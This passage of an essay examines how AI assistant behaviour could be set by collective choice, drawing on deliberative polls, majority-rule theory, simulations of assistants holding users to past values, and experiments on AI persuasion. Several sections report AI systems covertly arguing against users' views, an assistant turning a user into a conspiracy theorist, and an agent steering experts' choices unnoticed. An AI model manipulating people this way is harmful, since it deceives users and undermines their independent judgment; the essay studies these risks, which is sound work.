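List suggests how a discussion might lead to such rankings. The group settles on the left-right order that already fits the most people's rankings, and everyone else moves to the nearest ranking that fits it. For example, the three council members who disagree about the vacant lot rank the options park, garage, school; garage, school, park; and school, park, garage. If they decide that the question is about construction costs, the order might be park, garage, school. The first two rankings fit this order, and the third member, who ranked the garage last, swaps it with the park. The garage now beats each of the other options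 by two votes to one.

But the council might have decided that the question was about traffic. The school would then have won, because it falls between the garage, which is the busiest, and the park, which is the quietest. If the council had decided that the question was about what is best for children, the park would have won, because it falls between the school and the garage. Each order fits the starting rankings of two of the three members, so those rankings give no reason to choose one order over another. Discussion removes the cycle, but the result depends on who persuades the council what the question is about.

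### Evidence from deliberative polls

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues to test whether discussion brings rankings closer to a shared order. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question competing experts. At the end, they answer the interview questions again.

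Six of the polls were about electricity in Texas. The others concerned the British monarchy, whether Australia should become a republic, and local questions in New Haven, Connecticut. For each issue, List and colleagues found the left-right order that fit the largest share of participants and compared that share before and after the weekend. I have averaged the shares within each level of public attention:

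| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share fitting the best order, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The levels in different rows aren't directly comparable. If nobody ranks two options equally, the share can't fall below two-thirds with three options but can fall to one-third with four. A rough adjustment for this left the pattern of increases the same. The biggest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. That question had been little discussed, and its four options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. Riker had accepted that discussion could produce a common view of this kind, but expected it only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that many important issues get little attention.

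There is also evidence about why the rankings changed. The share rose by an average of 15 percentage points among participants who did best on factual questions afterwards, and by 5 points among the rest. This suggests that people were learning rather than simply copying politicians, though well-informed participants may differ from the others in other ways. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half tax sharing. In each half, rankings on tax sharing moved closer to a shared order mostly or entirely around the time that group discussed it, which is good evidence that the event itself caused the change.

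Some of the increase may come from people breaking ties, since ties can stop a ranking from fitting any order. In one Texas poll on electricity policies, only 149 of 232 participants had a recorded first choice at the start, compared with 224 at the end. But tie-breaking can't be the whole explanation, because in another Texas poll 215 of 222 participants had a first choice both times and the share still rose by 9 points.

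Over the weekends, participants came to agree more about what was in dispute, but they mostly didn't move closer to agreement on the issues themselves. A measure of how far they shared the same first choice rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell on average.

It is less clear that the polls needed discussion to avoid cycles. On all thirteen issues, one option beat every other before the discussion began, so there was no cycle at the top for discussion to remove. Mackie argues that cycles are absent or trivial among ordinary voters, and that something other than discussion might prevent them just as well. List also notes that in a large electorate, a slight departure from every ranking being equally common is often enough to make a cycle very unlikely.

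The weekends did change which option beat all the others on eight of the thirteen issues. In the Australian poll, participants could choose between a republic with a directly elected president, a republic whose parliament appointed the president, and keeping the Queen. Over the weekend, the number who put direct election first fell from 170 to 67, and the number who put parliamentary appointment first rose from 69 to 209. In the national referendum of November 1999, voters rejected a republic with parliamentary appointment by about 55% to 45%.

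The comparison with the referendum is imperfect, because voters there could only say yes or no, and people who give up a weekend to talk about the constitution may not be typical. Still, a government would have learned different things about what Australians wanted depending on whether it asked people before or after the weekend. Single-peaked rankings don't settle which answer to use. In the chatbot example, all three columns of the table are single-peaked, with setting out both sides as the middle option, so there is no cycle. Plurality and Borda still produce different results for the same nine people, and a clear majority approves each time.

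## What a collective decision does to people who are outvoted

In the chatbot example, three of the nine people want the chatbot to decline political questions, and they lose under both plurality and Borda. If each of the nine had their own assistant, those three could have one that declines. With a shared chatbot, they would have grounds to complain even if the developer knew exactly what everyone wanted on the day of the vote, because other people's preferences, which may change within a week, determine how their assistant behaves.

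### Binding yourself and binding others

Suppose Omar tells his assistant on Monday to argue for an answer on political questions, and regrets it by Thursday. He changes the setting after putting up with an annoying assistant for three days. Now suppose a company polls 100 users on Monday, 52 choose the arguing assistant, and the company gives it to everyone. By Thursday, five of the 52 have changed their minds, so 53 users have an assistant they don't want, including the 48 who never wanted it.

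The argument that this is a special problem for voting runs as follows:

- Overruling other people needs a justification that nobody owes for acting on their own changing wishes.
- In voting models, the justification is that more people prefer the result.
- If that preference was momentary, or if the way of asking produced it, it is a weaker reason to overrule anyone.
- Unstable preferences therefore damage a voting model in a way that they don't damage an assistant with one user.

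If this is right, the objection is specific to collective decisions. The harm disappears when only one person is involved, and giving each person a separate assistant would avoid at least some of it.

Most people would agree that overruling others needs a justification, but the justification is hard to state. *The Conditions for Majoritarian Obligation* (2015) credits Georg Simmel, a founder of sociology, with asking why a minority should submit to a majority that isn't forcing it to. In *Majority Rule*, Novak (2014) surveys the research and finds that scholars have paid little attention to why minorities comply.

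The claim that a majority's passing preferences do less to justify overruling a minority is easier to dispute, because the minority's preferences may be just as unstable. Suppose 100 people vote 55–45 to let a chatbot joke about religion. Twenty of the 55 have no view and picked "yes" because it came first on the screen, while all 45 opponents have objected to such jokes for years. If "no" had come first, the result would have been 35–65. It is hard to justify the jokes to the 45 by saying that most people want them. But if the 45 had no firm view either, they would have lost something they hardly cared about, and the company would have no reason to side with them.

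The argument is therefore strongest when an unsettled majority overrules a settled minority. A simple vote count doesn't show when this happens, because it gives a whim and a lifelong conviction equal weight.

### Whether a fair procedure is enough

One reply is that the result binds people because everyone had an equal say, not because more people preferred it, so it doesn't matter where their preferences came from. Similarly, if two passengers toss a coin for the last seat on a bus, the loser has no grounds for complaint even if the winner didn't really want to sit down.

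This reply explains why people who disagree should accept the result. Gosepath's *Comment on Rainer Forst's "The Rule of Reasons"* (2001) criticizes a theory of democracy for relying so heavily on the possibility of consensus that it can't account for majority rule as a remedy for disagreement. The reply avoids this problem because an equal say doesn't require consensus.

But a coin toss also treats people equally, so equal treatment alone gives a company no reason to poll people instead of tossing a coin between two kinds of chatbot. The usual reason to prefer a vote is that it responds to what people want. When a group of 100 splits 60–40, a vote satisfies 60 people and a coin toss satisfies 50 on average. The vote about religious jokes lacked this advantage. It overruled 45 people with firm objections for the sake of 35 who wanted the jokes, whereas a coin toss would have given the objectors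 an even chance of getting their way.

If the wording or order of the options decides the result, the procedure is also less equal than it looks, because whoever wrote the question had far more influence than any voter. Equal procedure is therefore a better defense of counting whims that people bring to the vote than of counting preferences that the pollster produced. This defense hardly applies to ordinary RLHF, in which a company pays a few raters to compare responses and most users have no say.

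Another reply is that elections also rely on unstable preferences. Voters change their minds in the last week, follow their party or vote on their mood, and the winner still governs, so unstable preferences don't by themselves make a majority decision illegitimate. But elections also protect the losers. Governments serve limited terms, the opposition can start campaigning the next day, and courts can enforce rights that a majority can't easily remove. Many countries also require more than a simple majority to change the constitution, a change that is harder to undo than an ordinary law. So the comparison supports voting on AI only if the losers can reopen the question, as Buchanan thought majority decisions must allow.

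### Whether a trained model is provisional

A trained model behaves in broadly the same way until its developer changes it. Tomašev and colleagues note that RLHF and direct preference optimization both aim at "a static snapshot of preferences" from when the developer collected the data.

Companies replace their models, often within months, but this doesn't let users reopen a decision. On the city council that disagreed about the vacant lot, any two members could vote to change the plan. Users who dislike a chatbot's behavior can complain or switch to another company, but they can't call a vote. The developer decides when to ask again, whom to ask and what to ask about, and it can train the next model on old ratings.

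Written principles are somewhat better in this respect. Tomašev and colleagues say these principles make the values behind a model easier to audit and revise. A developer can rewrite one principle about political questions without collecting thousands of new comparisons, though the developer still has to get the model to follow the new version.

How much it matters to ask people again depends on how their opinions are changing. Suppose 40% of users want a chatbot to present both sides of political questions, while 60% want it to argue for an answer. If support for presenting both sides grows by four percentage points a year, it reaches 52% in year 3 and 60% in year 5.

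| Arrangement | When supporters of setting out both sides get their way | Share of users with the wrong behavior, averaged over years 0–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Train once | Never | 50% |
| Poll every two years | Year 4 | 45% |
| Poll every year | Year 3 | 44% |
| Separate assistants, kept up to date | Immediately | 0% |

Polling more often hardly reduces the number of dissatisfied users, because a close vote disappoints nearly half of them whichever side wins. But it does let a growing minority get its way once it becomes the majority. If the company trains only once, the side outvoted in year 0 still doesn't get its way in year 5, when it outnumbers the other side three to two.

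When polls are frequent, a large, evenly divided electorate whose members waver will often reverse its decision for no good reason. Frequent polls may also record a majority that is about to disappear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people talked with a chatbot that argued for a political position, and only 36–42% of the immediate change in opinion remained a month later.

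A company could guard against this by requiring a new majority to win two votes, a month apart. Suppose 48% of users support a change, and a persuasive campaign raises this to 52% just before the first vote. If 40% of that gain lasts until the second vote, support will have fallen to 49.6% and the change will fail. A lasting majority would have to wait only one more month. The company could instead require 55% support for any change, but this favors whichever side won first. In the example with annual polls, it would delay the switch from year 3 to year 4.

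### Where separate assistants fail

With separate assistants, a minority doesn't have to become a majority to get what it wants. In *De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule*, Scharpf similarly argues that if the European Union made laws by majority vote, it would have to let individual countries opt out for those laws to be democratically legitimate.

Opting out works only when the consequences fall on the people who opt out. Suppose a restaurant owner wants help writing a hundred fake reviews of a competitor. If the assistant serves only its user, it harms the competitor, who had no vote on its behavior. A shared rule against fake reviews would protect the competitor but overrule the owner. The same conflict arises with threatening messages, instructions for making weapons, and assistants that negotiate with other people. In each case, someone has to live with a decision they disagree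 with, so giving people separate assistants doesn't avoid the problem.

One compromise is to vote on behavior that affects third parties and let users choose the rest, but people will disagree about where to draw the line. An assistant that always agrees with its user may seem to affect only that user, but it also affects a coworker when it helps the user write a complaint about them. Users can't each draw this line for themselves, because it is meant to protect other people. The compromise reduces the number of collective decisions, but the remaining ones are often those with the most at stake.

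Separate assistants may also become alike. Tomašev and colleagues extended their model to assistants that learn from one another's output, and simulated two people who never meet. When the assistants learned from each other much faster than from their users, they converged, and a lasting gap developed between each assistant's estimate of its user's values and the user's actual values.

### What happens to a whole population

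In their main simulations, Tomašev and colleagues model 1,000 people and their assistants to examine how separate assistants might affect a society whose norms are changing. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space, where 40 dimensions are common to the whole society and 20 matter only within the person's own community. A simulation runs for 10,000 steps by default. In some simulations, the values that suit current conditions sometimes jump suddenly as well as drifting.

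After a jump, as with steady drift, people lag further behind when their assistants pull harder toward their past values, and they take longer to recover. In one experiment, an extreme jump came at step 30 and the experiment ran until step 150. People whose assistants pulled weakly recovered quickly, while those with a pull five times as strong stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants, another instance of the trust trap.

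In the model's equations, with the default settings and without neighbors or random changes, the gap between a person's values and the new conditions eventually halves every 14 steps if there is no assistant, every 32 steps with the weak pull, and every 89 steps with the strong one.

Separate assistants could therefore protect a minority from being outvoted but make it harder for its members to win other people over, because those people's assistants hold them to their earlier views. Tomašev and colleagues find a further slowdown if institutions follow the population's values. When institutions respond as quickly as people learn and the other settings are left at their defaults, conditions change at half their natural speed without assistants and at a third with them.

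One proposed remedy is for the assistant to pull less when its user is out of step with current conditions. In a simulation, this works well only if the assistant also updates its picture of the user faster. Otherwise the assistant relies on an outdated picture and pulls the user back after they have adapted.

The effect is different in a version of the model where every assistant balances what it learns about its user against the same fixed set of principles, a "constitution". Tomašev and colleagues consider two groups whose conditions suit opposite values, +1 and −1, with the constitution at 0. If the assistants give the constitution and the user equal weight, and the groups have no contact, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5 under the default settings. Each group has moved halfway toward a position that suits neither.

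The same equations can describe a constitution that a majority has chosen. If the constitution is at +1, the group at +1 stays there, while the outvoted group moves from −1 to 0, halfway to the majority's position. A later poll might then find little opposition and seem to confirm the original decision. Regular polling is therefore a weaker protection than it looks, because the people who would have voted for a change have spent years using an assistant that argues for the other side.

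These results follow from assumptions the researchers chose without fitting their model to data about real people. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that adapting isn't always good. If the new conditions include weaker protection of human rights, an assistant that holds people to their old values might be protecting them.

### Winning by changing other people's minds

Shared decisions also give people a reason to change one another's preferences. If Omar and his neighbor vote on how blunt their shared assistant should be, the neighbor can gain a vote by changing Omar's mind. With separate assistants, Omar's preference wouldn't affect the neighbor's assistant.

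Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values so that the resulting decision suits whoever took the action. The combined values depend on whose values count, how they are measured, and which rule combines them, and people can interfere with each of these. Designers might count only their allies, ask loaded questions, or divide voters into convenient groups. For example, if nine voters are split into three groups of three and a majority of groups decides, four voters can win by holding 2–1 majorities in two groups.

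Outsiders can also interfere with a collective decision. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everyone with rival views, so an AI system designed to follow the combined values of everyone currently alive will follow the killer's. He also imagines a country building an advanced AI system to follow the values of all living humans, which gives a rival country a motive to attack. And if AI systems counted as members of society, someone could outvote humans by making copies of an AI system.

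Baum's definition is deliberately broad and includes honest argument and teaching ethics, which he considers good because people need open debate to refine their views. Anyone running such a system must therefore separate good influence from bad. The system's combined values can't supply the standard, because the influence partly determines those values. A standard concerned only with counting, measuring and combining values accurately would not even rule out murder, since the dead are no longer counted. Baum concludes that AI ethics should not rely on social choice alone.

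Baum also writes that many of these problems are "unique to social choice ethics", because changing people's values can't corrupt a system that doesn't take its values from people. But this doesn't distinguish groups from individuals. Baum treats an assistant aligned with one person as social choice with a single member, and a system can manipulate that member, as one did when it turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

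When a group shares one assistant, persuading a small number of people can change it for everyone. Suppose a million people choose between two versions by majority vote, and 504,000 prefer version A to version B. Someone who wants B to win has to persuade 4,001 people to switch. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48–75, including the cost of reaching people. At that price, about $190,000–300,000 would change the assistant for all million people, including the 499,999 who still prefer A. If everyone had a separate assistant, the same money would change only 4,001 of them.

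The leverage depends on the margin. If 600,000 people preferred A, the campaign would have to persuade 100,001 of them, at a cost of about $5–7.5 million. Influencing a small jury would be much cheaper. If 1,000 jurors were split 504–496, the campaign would have to persuade only five of the majority, though it would need to find out who the jurors are.

A pooled reward model has no threshold, so the incentive is spread more evenly. If 60% of a million raters prefer A and a campaign persuades 5,000 of them to switch, the result of a majority vote doesn't change, but in a strongly trained model like the one described earlier, the odds in favor of A would fall from about 58:1 to about 47:1.

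In an ordinary election, both sides can campaign, and their efforts partly cancel out. In a vote on an AI assistant, the developer may have no equal opponent, because it can talk to every voter through the assistant.

### How far AI moves opinion

The best evidence on whether an assistant could quietly do this comes from a field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

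Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

The covert effect is small and could be close to zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of around 0.04 standard deviations between two of them. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make the estimate more precise.

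A one-point shift can still reverse a very close vote. If 1% of the 504,000 people who prefer A changed their minds, B would gain 5,040 votes and win. To change the result, openly persuasive conversations would have to be held with about 19,000 of A's supporters if they had the 21-point effect, or about 48,000 if the vote took place a month later and 40% of the effect remained. These estimates rely on results about an economic policy, and people may be easier or harder to persuade about how a chatbot should behave.

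Other experiments leave little doubt that AI is persuasive when people are paying attention. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) surveyed 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Its advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster, since experts who had practiced with a coaching tool could match an AI restricted to human speed and message length.

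Simon thinks getting people's attention is the harder problem, which would explain why covert argument did so little. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues there is no evidence that this persuasive power has carried over from studies to the real world.

However, whoever runs the vote has much less trouble getting people's attention, because people who answer a poll have to read the question and members of a citizens' panel spend hours with the briefing materials. A developer that wants a particular result can word the question, choose the examples, or have an AI system explain the options, without needing to slip arguments into everyday chats for eight weeks.

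People may also be easier to influence on questions where they have no firm view. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to analyze a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent favored. Participants chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

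Those decisions were technical, and some participants may have gone along with the agent to save effort without being persuaded. But many questions about a chatbot's behavior, such as how often it should ask for clarification, are probably more like choosing a statistical method than choosing an economic policy on which people already have opinions. If an AI system helps people think through such questions before they vote, its leanings could decide the result for everyone, and the voters might sincerely believe the choice was their own.
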